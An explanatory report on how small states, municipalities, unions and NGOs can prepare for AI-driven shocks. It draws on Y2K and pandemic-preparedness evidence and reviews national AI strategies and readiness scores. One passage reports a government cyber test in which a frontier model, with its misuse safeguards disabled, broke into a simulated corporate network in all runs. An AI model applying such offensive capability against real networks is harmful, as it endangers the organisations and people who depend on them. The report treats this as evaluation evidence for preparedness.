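# How Small States, Cities, Unions and NGOs Can Prepare for AI Disruption

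## Who has to prepare, and for what

AI disruption is sudden or fast-growing harm to public services, security, jobs or public finances that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or worsens. The harm is a shock when it arrives faster than normal budgets, laws and staffing can adjust. Large governments and companies have specialist teams, reserves and some influence over the firms that build AI to help them respond. Small states, municipalities, trade unions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) mostly lack these, although they run the services, represent the workers and support the people a shock would affect.

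### Four kinds of actor

A small state is a country with a small population and administration, but there is no single cut-off. The World Bank (2023) counts countries with 1.5 million people or fewer. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations, has 108 members, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its members include Singapore, which is rich and technically strong, and island states with very small administrations, so population alone is a poor guide to how well a country can prepare.

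Of the four actors, only a state can pass laws, levy national taxes and sign treaties. It can ban a use of AI or rewrite its unemployment insurance rules. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found in its *Preliminary Report* that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack technical staff who can judge AI. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI.

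Municipalities decide how local services run and what to buy for them. Depending on the country, these services may include water, schools, social care or buses. Municipalities spend mostly within annual budgets, and national law often limits the taxes and debt they may raise. Their officials know in detail who uses a service and where it tends to fail. Few officials can examine how a software product works, and a town with one or two IT staff may have to rely on the supplier's account of what a system does.

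A union can bargain, strike and, in some countries, use a legal right to information before an employer brings in new technology. It has little direct say outside the employment relationship. Its money comes largely from members' dues, so a wave of layoffs would cut its income just as demand for its help rose. But its members see tasks disappear and vacancies go unfilled well before the change appears in national statistics, which gives the union information that governments lack.

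NGOs choose their own programmes, and they can publicise abuses, advise people and bring court cases. Donors often tie grants to projects, so a charity may have money for a new app but none to secure its old database. If the charity works with refugees or victims of violence, that database can hold very sensitive information about them that no public register has. This information is useful to policymakers, but it also makes the charity an attractive target for attackers.

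### What AI can do in late 2026, and who controls it

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now do office work in addition to answering questions. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records and draft summaries of online research. The model took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and scored 72.6%, so somebody still has to check its work. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI has a system for its own research that takes on well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

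Attackers can use the same skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the trials, and Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, and no defenders were active on the network. The result measures what the model can do, and an ordinary customer would get less out of it with the safeguards on. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

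The pace of AI progress matters to governments and organizations that plan by the year. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks they can complete would become about three to eight times longer over a twelve-month budget.

Control over all this is concentrated in a few countries and companies. In 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China hosted 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. The panel's figures show where the machines are, which is not always where their owners are, and they exclude undisclosed clusters. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private firms accounted for 91%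 of the total. Further up the supply chain, single companies hold 80% or more of some markets, including NVIDIA in chip design and TSMC in advanced chip production.

For a town or a union, this means that private firms in two countries decide which models it may use, at what price and with what safeguards. Open-weight models reduce this dependence because anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot revoke them. Sensitive data can also stay on local machines. But the developer cannot watch for misuse, and a criminal can strip out the safeguards.

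### Four shocks

Cyberattacks and fraud become easier when AI supplies the skill. A criminal who speaks no Swahili can have a model write to thousands of people in fluent Swahili, posing as their mobile-money provider and asking for their PINs. The UN panel cites mobile-money scams in East Africa as an example of misuse that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss. The panel also says that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

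A small country can lose jobs and tax revenue because of a decision made abroad. Suppose an insurer closes a claims centre there with 300 staff and gives the work to an AI service rented from a foreign company. The state loses income tax and social contributions and pays more in benefits, while the rental fee becomes income in another country. Nobody knows yet how common such cases will be. By July 2026 the panel could cite a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish data showed effects close to zero. The technology was the same in both countries, so institutions probably explain part of the difference.

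An AI service that people rely on can also fail, or its supplier can withdraw it. A group of clinics might replace its interpreters with an AI translation service. If the supplier then goes bankrupt, or its government restricts exports, doctors may suddenly be unable to talk to some of their patients, and the interpreters may have found other work. The panel expects national security concerns to limit access to the most powerful models, and it lists withdrawing computing power as a way for countries to coerce one another.

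Public bodies can cause harm through the AI systems they buy. For example, a town might buy a system to flag suspicious housing-benefit claims that was trained on the records of a much richer city. If the system flags families with irregular earnings and the office stops their payments, some may fall behind on rent before anyone reviews their cases. The town could prevent this by testing the system on its own past claims or by not buying it. Municipalities cannot prevent the other shocks, such as criminals using a new model or a foreign supplier going bankrupt, and can only limit the damage.

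One event can also set off several shocks. An attack on a software supplier may cut off every town that uses its products.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be estimated, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Fire is an example of risk, because a city with decades of fire records can estimate roughly how many homes will burn next year and weigh the cost of another fire engine against the losses it would prevent. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction from the US research organisation RAND, describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters.

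AI disruption meets all three conditions in some areas. Economists disagree about how quickly firms will replace staff. Nobody has a long enough record of supplier withdrawals to estimate a yearly rate. A claimant who gets a decision in a day may value an automated benefits office very differently from the clerk who used to work there. The pace of the technology is also uncertain. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate or, if AI began to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically. AI has already begun to speed up that research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes agents (AI systems that plan and act with little supervision) producing more than three days of research output for each human working day.

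Some parts of the problem remain ordinary risks that can be measured. A municipality can count the fraudulent emails its staff receive each month and ask a supplier how many hours its service was down last year. Preparing is harder where no such counts exist.

Uncertainty about the chance of AI disruption is especially hard on small budgets. Suppose a town depends on an AI system to process benefits, and losing it without warning would cost €2 million. For €100,000 a year, the town could avoid that loss by maintaining a fallback, a tested way to keep a service running when its usual system fails. If the yearly chance of losing the system is 1%, the expected loss is €20,000 a year, and the fallback costs more than it is expected to save. At 20%, the expected loss is €400,000 a year, and the fallback is well worth paying for. Honest advisers could give the town either estimate. A large government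 can pay for the fallback and several other protections, but the town may be able to afford only one or two measures, so a wrong guess could use up its budget.

Some forecasters object that every budget implies odds, even if nobody names them, and that a careful guess is better than a hidden one. The objection is fair, and the town can put its figures to better use by finding the break-even point. Dividing €100,000 by €2 million gives 5%, the yearly chance at which the fallback starts to pay for itself. The town then only needs to ask whether anyone can confidently put the chance below 5%, which is far easier than finding the true figure.

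RAND recommends choosing measures that work across a wide range of futures, rather than the best one for a single forecast, and adjusting them as new information arrives. A robust measure helps in many possible futures and does little harm in the rest. Planners for larger countries have begun to work in a similar way. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) bases its analysis on four scenarios. Waiting for certainty carries risks. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they decide, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act on it.

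### Exposure, coping capacity and adaptive capacity

Disaster planners have long worked with hazards they cannot prevent, and three of their concepts also apply to AI. The concepts are easiest to see in a town beside a river.

The town's exposure is how much it stands to lose if the river floods, counting the houses, the school and the power station on low ground. Disaster agencies use the word a little more narrowly. The UN disaster risk office's definition, *Exposure* (UNDRR, 2017), covers the people, buildings and other assets in hazard-prone areas. A flood on empty land harms nobody, and PreventionWeb's *Exposure* states the general rule that a hazard without exposure brings no risk.

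Coping capacity is the ability to respond with the people, money and powers already in place. For the town, it consists of boats, sandbags, trained volunteers, a cash reserve and a mayor with the authority to order an evacuation. *Annex II*, the glossary to the 2022 report on climate impacts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes coping as a short- and medium-term response. UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017) adds that coping capacity takes continuing awareness, resources and good management in normal times as well as in disasters. The town, for example, has to repair its boats and replace volunteers who move away.

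Adaptive capacity is the ability to change institutions and habits so that the next shock does less harm. The town uses it to move the school uphill, stop issuing building permits on the flood plain and train new volunteers. The IPCC definition also includes taking advantage of opportunities. The two capacities compete for money, so a town that spends everything on sandbags every spring can't afford to move its school.

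For the clinics with the AI interpreter, exposure is the number of patients who cannot speak to a doctor without it. Coping capacity is a current list of human interpreters and the money to call them in tomorrow. Adaptive capacity is the ability to write the next contract differently or to train bilingual nurses. The comparison with flood risk fails in one respect, because a flood plain stays roughly where it is for decades, while exposure to AI changes each time a department adopts a new tool or a supplier adds an AI feature to software the department already uses.

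### The same staff for benefits and for protection

An organisation could lower part of its exposure by using no AI at all, but it would give up large benefits. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, and the UN panel credits the programme with saving the sight of thousands. The screening worked because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found. Useful tools need not be expensive. The World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026) describes "small AI", practical and affordable systems for places with few resources, and points to a collection of more than 100 uses from over 65 countries. The bank has also urged poorer countries to adopt AI while they can still catch up, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*. Avoiding AI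 would not stop fraud or job losses either, since criminals and foreign employers use it whatever a town decides.

Adopting AI and protecting against disruption draw on the same few people. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations release (2026) that the benefits of AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Defence against shocks needs much the same things. In a small administration, the officer who could set up a translation tool for the front desk is often the one who would test the backups and read the supplier's contract, so time spent on one job delays the others. New tools also add to the systems that staff must monitor, secure and be ready to replace. Some of the work serves both purposes. To find out where AI could help, a town has to list its services, the data behind them and the suppliers they depend on, and the same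 list shows where a failure would do harm.

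## What was learned from preparing for Y2K and pandemics

In the late 1990s, organisations around the world had to list their systems and suppliers because of a single fault in how computers stored dates, known as Y2K (short for "year 2000"). Twenty years later, COVID-19 tested governments' pandemic plans. Countries with very small administrations prepared for both, and people still disagree about how much the preparation achieved.

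### The date fault and its repair

For decades programmers had saved storage space by recording only the last two digits of a year, so a computer could not tell 2000 from 1900. In 1999 a pension program could subtract 35 from 99 and correctly find that a woman born in 1935 was 64. A year later it would subtract 35 from 00, get minus 35 and perhaps stop her pension. The same error could appear wherever a program compared or sorted dates, and large organisations ran millions of lines of code, much of it old and poorly documented.

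US federal agencies took their repair procedure from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Under GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), staff first list every system, the service it supports, its owner, the outside bodies it exchanges data with and whether anyone still has the source code. Managers then rank the systems by the consequences of failure. Systems that an agency cannot work without must be ready in time, while marginal ones can wait. GAO wanted the people who ran the services to help with the ranking, because a technician may not know which failure would hurt the public most.

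Programmers next converted, replaced or scrapped the systems in order of priority. GAO offered IBM's four stages of testing as a model: a single program, then linked programs, then the whole system, and finally a run with live data. It told agencies to finish repairs by mid-1998, which left about 18 months for testing and installation. Agencies also had to write contingency plans, including for partners that sent faulty data or none.

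The procedure got nearly all of the most important federal systems ready in time. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that 21% of these systems in the 24 main federal departments and agencies could handle the new dates in May 1997, and 99.9% could by December 1999. Some faults still occurred. Medical providers, most of which had not upgraded their software, sent the Medicare health insurance programme at least 50,475 claims with dates in 1900 or 2099. In Oregon, one fault delayed welfare payments by a day. The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, including $8.5 billion in the federal government.

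### Help for countries with few specialists

Poorer countries started preparing for Y2K late. In late 1998, only 39.5% of 139 developing countries surveyed by the World Bank had a national coordinator and an action plan, according to *The Millennium Bug & Development* (Amenta and Alfred, 1999). By mid-1999 the bank considered it too late for most developing countries to avoid all disruption and urged them to write contingency plans for vital services such as water, power and health care. One of its directors predicted that the least prepared would suffer the worst damage.

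Some of the money for poorer countries came through infoDev, a World Bank programme for information technology in development. Nine governments gave it more than $39 million for Y2K. According to infoDev's *Annual Report 2000* (2000), the programme awarded 140 grants worth nearly $26 million to 106 countries and nine NGOs. Planning grants averaged $99,000 and implementation grants $329,000. infoDev also sent 35 missions to help governments assess their risks and plan for failures.

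Countries preparing for Y2K needed information as much as money, and a small new body, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), supplied it. The United Nations sponsored the center, which opened in February 1999 with World Bank funding and closed about a year later. Its staff sent bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 correspondents in over 170 countries, organised 45 regional conferences, and ran a status watch in which 159 countries reported how they were doing before and after the date change. The center did not repair any systems itself. By its count, donors gave developing countries more than $100 million in direct project aid, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. Private organisations worldwide spent an estimated $200 billion.

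The center found that national coordinators usually predicted their own country's outcome better than outside experts did, though it had an interest in praising its own network. Finland's gas company, for example, depended completely on Russian gas and correctly dismissed some analysts' fears about the supply. infoDev credits the grants with successful programmes in more than 100 countries, but their effect is hard to judge because no country suffered serious disruption, with or without a grant.

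### Why countries that spent little suffered little

Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet the country came through about as well as Britain or the United States. Spending comparisons exaggerated the difference in preparation. According to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, Britain spent an estimated £20 billion, and the £1.6 million often quoted for Italy covered only the running costs of its coordination office. Even so, many countries clearly did much less than the English-speaking ones, and people have offered several explanations for why they avoided serious problems.

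One lesson from Y2K is that experts overstated the threat. The economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points out that small businesses and schools that had repaired nothing reopened in January 2000 with few problems. Many organisations had also entered their 2000 financial year during 1999, and none reported the failure of a critical system. Because consultants had expected 35% of all failures to come in 1999, he argues that the best forecast for critical failures in 2000 was zero. The evidence on chips inside lifts, power stations and other equipment strongly supports him. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. A year later, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), tests pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

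The case is weaker for payroll, benefits and accounting software. The 1999 record partly reflects repairs that organisations had already made. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, nearly all of which the public never noticed. Official counts missed some later faults. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia and Germany, had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described some there. In a lecture on the bug, Thomas (2017) credits the repair work with making the consequences much milder. Quiggin, however, argues that if companies could fix the hidden faults before their customers noticed, they could have waited for most systems to fail before repairing them, and done thorough work in advance only on the few that had to run without a break.

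Others say that countries that spent less had fewer computers. E-Commerce Times reported that, before the date change, the cooperation center forecast moderate effects partly because few of the world's infrastructures used digital controls. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that people in developing countries were more used to coping when things went wrong. This may well explain what happened in the poorest countries, but not in Italy, where computers were widespread. The center's figures also count against it as a general explanation. Its index of Y2K spending was adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, but still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden.

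Late starters could also reuse work that others had paid for. In 1996, repairing business software on large computers cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998. Automated tools instead cut the price to a few cents. Early starters had found that serious chip faults occurred in only a few situations, so others didn't have to test every lift and telephone exchange. Quiggin argues that Australia should therefore have waited too. He may be right about a country that mostly uses other people's software, but if everyone had waited, there would have been no cheap tools to reuse.

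Some countries had not caught up. An analyst quoted by Computerworld said it was ridiculous to think Italy and Spain could suddenly be ready after lagging so far behind. The Senate committee found that most fixes abroad were temporary, with operators turning computer clocks back to an earlier date. Many companies and utilities also switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty over the New Year.

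The evidence suggests that the Y2K fault was real in office systems but that experts greatly exaggerated it in equipment. Reused repairs and simple workarounds probably protected most late starters. The research firm IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion. Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers* shows that IDC based this figure partly on how little had gone wrong in countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. But those countries could use tools that American spending had helped to create, so their low spending does not show how little the United States could have spent.

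Nobody established at the time whether the Y2K repairs were worth the money. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and Quiggin found that the government's only public account of the programme was a 17-page report that didn't compare costs and benefits. He attributes both the spending and the lack of evaluation to incentives. An adviser who proposed waiting for failures would gain little by being right and be blamed if a system crashed, whereas one who proposed repairing everything could claim success if nothing went wrong. He suggests officially assigning someone to argue against the consensus.

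Some Y2K spending also protected organisations against other shocks. Many had no complete inventory of their systems before Y2K, and preparing for it also taught them which suppliers they relied on. MIT's *Y2K readiness helped NYC on 9/11* (2002) reports a lecture in which Rae Zimmerman, an infrastructure researcher at New York University, credited Y2K preparation for the quick recovery of the city's computing systems after the attacks of September 2001.

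### A preparedness score meets a pandemic

Public health offers a better test, because researchers had scored countries' preparedness shortly before COVID-19, in the Global Health Security Index of October 2019. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security assessed 195 countries for the index. They used 140 questions in six categories, covering matters such as laboratories, trained epidemiologists and rehearsals of response plans.

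Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security index tended to report more deaths per million people. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, between index scores and reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.37 for scores from the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation. If the scores measured useful preparation, both correlations should have been clearly negative. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reviewed the published tests and concluded that the index had failed most of them.

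The link between pandemic preparedness and COVID-19 deaths depended heavily on when researchers measured it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, the better-prepared countries had more deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning the better-prepared countries had fewer deaths per head. This was a small group of fairly rich countries, so the reversal may not hold elsewhere.

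Reported deaths are also a poor measure of actual deaths. A country with good laboratories and registries finds and records more of its COVID-19 deaths, so good preparation can make its figures look worse. Counting excess deaths, those above the number expected in a normal year, avoids much of this problem. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* uses estimates by *The Economist*, in which Russia, Mexico and India had more excess deaths per head than the United States or Brazil, two countries with many reported deaths. Age also affects the comparison, because COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations.

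*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both problems and controls for national income. The ratios below show how death rates changed with each 10% increase on the index, 300 days after a country's first reported case. A ratio below 1 means lower death rates in better-prepared countries, and the ranges show the uncertainty around each estimate.

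| Deaths counted | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, each 10% increase on the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the uncertainty range reaches a death ratio of 1.00, which would mean no effect. The link was stronger at 100 days (0.84), and strongest for the part of the Joint External Evaluation that covers detecting outbreaks (0.73). Preparation probably helped, most clearly at the start, but a comparison of whole countries cannot prove it, because well-prepared countries may differ in other ways that also save lives.

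### The UK's influenza plan

A high general score does not help much if the underlying plans assume the wrong threat. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government prepared for that one disease and did not allow for infection by people without symptoms, which turned out to be central to COVID-19. Asking people to stay at home when they feel ill stops much less of the spread if people without symptoms are also infectious.

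Mengesha and colleagues blame this gap for an ineffective response, although one missing assumption cannot explain everything that went wrong. An official review later recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how systems depend on one another. The UK's risk assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues argue that these limits exclude the unfamiliar risks of advanced AI, since experts' estimates of when it will arrive vary widely.

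### What carries over to AI

A town could follow most of the Y2K procedure this year. It can list its systems, note which ones contain AI and who supplies them, and rank them by how much a failure would harm residents. It can do this without a forecast because the ranking doesn't depend on what causes the failure. If losing the benefits system would leave families without rent money, the town needs a fallback whether the cause is a cyberattack, a bankruptcy or a bad software update. The UK's register also weighed how likely each threat was, but nobody can estimate that with much confidence for AI.

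Small governments and organisations can reuse one another's work on AI, but not as fully as they could reuse work on Y2K. A date fault in a payroll program was the same wherever the program was used, whereas an AI system that checks benefit claims can work in one city and fail in a poorer one. A town can learn from a neighbour's test that a product is insecure or its supplier unreliable, but it still needs to test the product on its own claims.

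Waiting for failures and then repairing them also works in fewer cases with AI than it did with Y2K, when most faults appeared quickly and staff could correct the results. It would suit an AI tool that drafts meeting minutes, because somebody would notice the mistakes and little depends on them. But if a system rejects valid claims, the error may go unnoticed because the people affected may never learn why, and nobody can undo a leak of a charity's client records. If a town rents its model from a foreign company, its staff may not be able to repair it at all.

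Y2K also had a known deadline, which helped coordinators get money and attention and let the cooperation center close once the date had passed. AI disruption has no deadline, so an organisation has to set its own review dates. It can also choose signposts, which are observable facts that show which way events are moving, and agree in advance what it will do when they change. This work costs money every year, so it is harder to fund with a project grant of the kind infoDev gave.

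Y2K was an agreed fault, and GAO could report that 99.9% of systems were ready because engineers could test whether a program handled the year 2000 correctly. AI disruption has no agreed fault to repair, and no test can certify that a town is ready for it. Criminals also change their methods when defences improve. Organisations that started late on Y2K, in 1999, had cheaper tools for the same problem, but those that start late on AI may have cheaper tools and a harder problem.

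The pandemic studies give reason for caution about scores and counts of incidents. National AI readiness scores, which governments often quote, need the same comparison with real outcomes before anyone relies on them. A municipality that looks carefully for AI-related fraud and errors will probably report more of them than a neighbour that does not look, and if a council or donor punishes high numbers, staff will stop counting. Keeping a log of each fault, how staff found it and whether a fallback worked takes little effort. It would also give a town evidence about whether its preparation made the difference, which almost nobody had after Y2K.

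## National AI strategies, readiness scores and checking your own exposure

National AI strategies, usually the first place a government looks to judge how well it has prepared for AI disruption, mainly describe what the country hopes to gain from AI. In a shock, officials also need to know who is in charge, what money that person can spend at once, and which trigger (the agreed value of a warning sign) starts the response. Neither Bhutan's strategy nor the handbook that small states compiled for one another settles any of this.

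### What small states have written down

IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, compiled the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) with Rwanda's technology ministry from the experiences of members of the Forum of Small States. Members told IMDA that they were short of money, data and skilled people, and that their home markets were too small to give them much say in how AI develops. The playbook's four chapters cover skills and infrastructure, the use of AI in industry and government, public trust, and international cooperation, mostly through short national examples. Estonia trains 10% of its public employees each year. Rwanda, with about one doctor per 10,000 patients, uses a chatbot to help call-centre nurses pick out the most urgent cases. Singapore offers two free toolkits for testing AI systems.

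The Playbook mainly covers preventing harm, through testing, guidelines and public education about scams and misinformation. It mentions incident reporting only as one of nine parts of Singapore's own framework for generative AI. It gives no advice on who should take over or how to pay for the response when, for example, a country's benefits system fails. IMDA presented the Playbook as a first collection of examples and asked members to add to it, so a state that has been through a serious failure could still contribute this advice.

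GovTech Agency's *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (2025) sets out uses for AI in eight areas, from farming and health to preserving the national language, Dzongkha. It also lists seven things the country needs to make them work, including computing power, skills and money. GovTech names eight risks, including job losses and cyberattacks. It proposes to address job losses through AI education, retraining and new AI industries, which may help over several years but would not replace the income of someone laid off next month. It also acknowledges that Bhutan's 2024 cybersecurity strategy has no explicit provisions for AI and recommends adding them. When GovTech published the strategy, the country had no dedicated AI budget and had not yet set up its planned national body to govern AI.

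Officials will review Bhutan's action plans once a year and the whole strategy after five years. This schedule fits the government's planning cycle, but the length of the software tasks AI can complete may grow several times over between yearly reviews. Bhutan treats natural hazards with more urgency. The strategy calls for better forecasts of glacial lake floods, to give people as much time as possible to evacuate, but includes nothing similar for a failed payment system or a wave of layoffs.

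Bhutan may also accidentally lose its ability to serve people in person when digital systems fail. About 80% of its systems for delivering public services are digital, yet citizens often still have to visit several offices. GovTech wants to end these visits through automation. The visits waste people's time, but they also keep clerks in practice at serving people over a counter, and offices will lose that skill unless they rehearse it.

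The Maldives was the first country in South Asia to complete an AI readiness assessment with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and it has set up a national centre on AI and data, MMTV (2026) reports. Corporate Maldives' *UNESCO Report Highlights Opportunities and Gaps in Maldives’ AI Readiness* describes substantial gaps in infrastructure, regulation, skills and public understanding. An AI Masterplan for 2025 to 2035 was still to come at that point. In May 2026 an official said the country had moved on to implementation, according to MBR.

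*South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (Shareef, 2026) reports that the Maldives' president announced an AI bill in April 2026, but that it was still missing from parliament's public list in early December. Shareef, a former minister of state there, also describes a seven-day public vote on 23 proposed government uses of AI, which counted for 30% of the score used to decide which to build first. He could not find the final results or any record of which systems had since gone into service, and he mentions no emergency lead, reserve or trigger among the year's steps. The government could use the same kind of vote to ask residents which existing services they could least do without.

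Trinidad and Tobago has a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence, but its National AI Framework was still in development in September 2026. UNESCO's assessment of the country's AI readiness had reached a final review in February, according to TTT's *Ministry Advances National AI Readiness Through UNESCO Validation Workshop* (2026). In May, before the framework was finished, the ministry signed an agreement with the education ministry to bring ChatGPT and Grammarly, a writing assistant, into education, TTT reports. Several institutions share the oversight of AI, which makes coordination harder, according to the UN Development Programme's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026). If a school tool leaked pupils' data, each institution might expect another to act.

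Rwanda, which helped write the Playbook, has a similar gap. In *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026), UNDP says its work there showed a need for clearer coordination and escalation of AI risks, where escalation means settling who must be told about a problem and who then decides.

### Adopt quickly or prepare first

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) comes close to arguing that poorer countries have little to fear from AI, which would make the lack of emergency planning matter less. The report estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group and 18.7% in the richer one. The jobs that stand to gain therefore outnumber the jobs at risk by more than three to one in poorer countries, but by only about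 a third in rich countries.

The bank explains that trained professionals are scarce in poorer countries, so a tool that helps a nurse or a farm adviser adds expertise that nobody was supplying. It recommends adopting existing tools first, then adapting them to local languages and conditions, and building advanced models only much later, if at all. Cheap tools can work through text messages and voice calls on basic phones. The bank also wants governments to hurry, because the internet took about 20 years to reach lower-income countries, while half of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries within six months. For regulation, it would start with voluntary industry standards and apply existing laws where the standards fall short.

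The job figures are reassuring about employment on average. They are less informative about a country where one industry could lose most of its jobs in a single year, and they don't cover cyberattacks, failed suppliers or wrongly stopped benefits. The bank does recognise the danger of depending on a few companies, and advises countries to make their systems work with several providers.

Small states may find that advice hard to follow. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Shareef argues that a small state buying a digital identity system may have two credible suppliers, and that its contract is too small to matter to either. Once the data sits in a foreign cloud, the state cannot move it without interrupting a service that people depend on. The data protection office that should check the system may have one to five technical staff. The state keeps its legal right to govern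 the system but loses the practical means, so each purchase adds to its exposure. Even Bhutan's planned national AI platform will begin on foreign AI services, and moving it to equipment inside the country depends on funding.

Refusing AI also has drawbacks. In one of Shareef's own examples, a minister may have to choose between a foreign company's secret cyclone model and no early-warning system at all. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) likewise warns that many countries already feel AI's disruptions while adopting it slowly, a combination that could widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

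Both sides want poorer countries to use AI and differ mainly on what should come first. UNDP argues that accountability is much harder to add after officials have built a system into their decisions. That seems right for a system that decides benefit payments, because the staff who knew the old method may have left by the time the system fails. Moving quickly, as the bank prefers, makes more sense for a service that sends farmers weather forecasts. If the supplier closes it, the farmers lose something useful but are no worse off than before it started.

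### Country studies and readiness scores

UNDP published two studies in July 2026 on how AI enters governments. One of them, *Small States, Big Signals*, draws on workshops, meetings and work inside eleven countries and territories. It concludes that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI through procurement, supplier contracts and software updates, or informally, without clear guidance. For example, a clerk who pastes a list of unpaid taxes into a free chatbot is deciding how the finance ministry uses AI, and no strategy document will record that decision.

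UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments completed between 2024 and 2026. It argues that once a country is using AI, an assessment should identify what holds the country back and where it is becoming dependent. UNDP did not rank the countries or add up their scores, and it says they are not a representative sample, partly because it carried out the assessments where governments asked for them. The study is therefore good evidence that these obstacles and dependencies occur, but weak evidence of how common they are. A single assessment can also rest on little data. For Bhutan's, UNDP held a workshop with just over 30 civil servants and collected just over 30 survey responses there, according to its *Advancing AI and Data for Sustainable Development in Bhutan*.

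Ministers more often quote two international scores. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and combines measures of digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, scores how ready governments are to use AI in public services. A finance minister can use these scores to see whether the country trails its neighbours in, say, internet access, and a donor can use them to decide where training would help.

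Readiness scores do not measure how much a country would lose in a shock. They rely on national figures, so a country's score would not immediately change if it handed payroll and customs to a single foreign supplier. Widespread internet use counts as a strength for adopting AI, but it also means that more people suffer when online services fail. No AI shock has yet been large enough to test the scores the way COVID-19 tested the Global Health Security Index.

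### A framework for exposure

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the harm a society could suffer and its means of responding. It sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. It is broader than exposure because it includes poverty and weak government. Coping capacity and adaptive capacity mean much the same as they do in flood planning. For cyberattacks, vulnerability includes how much people rely on digital services, coping capacity includes incident response and how quickly organisations install security updates, and adaptive capacity includes training future specialists.

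Many of these things are hard to measure directly, so the framework uses substitutes. For example, Gandhi and colleagues used the number of Australian accounts on GitHub, where programmers share code, as a substitute for the number of security professionals. This is a rough guide at best, since most programmers do not work in security.

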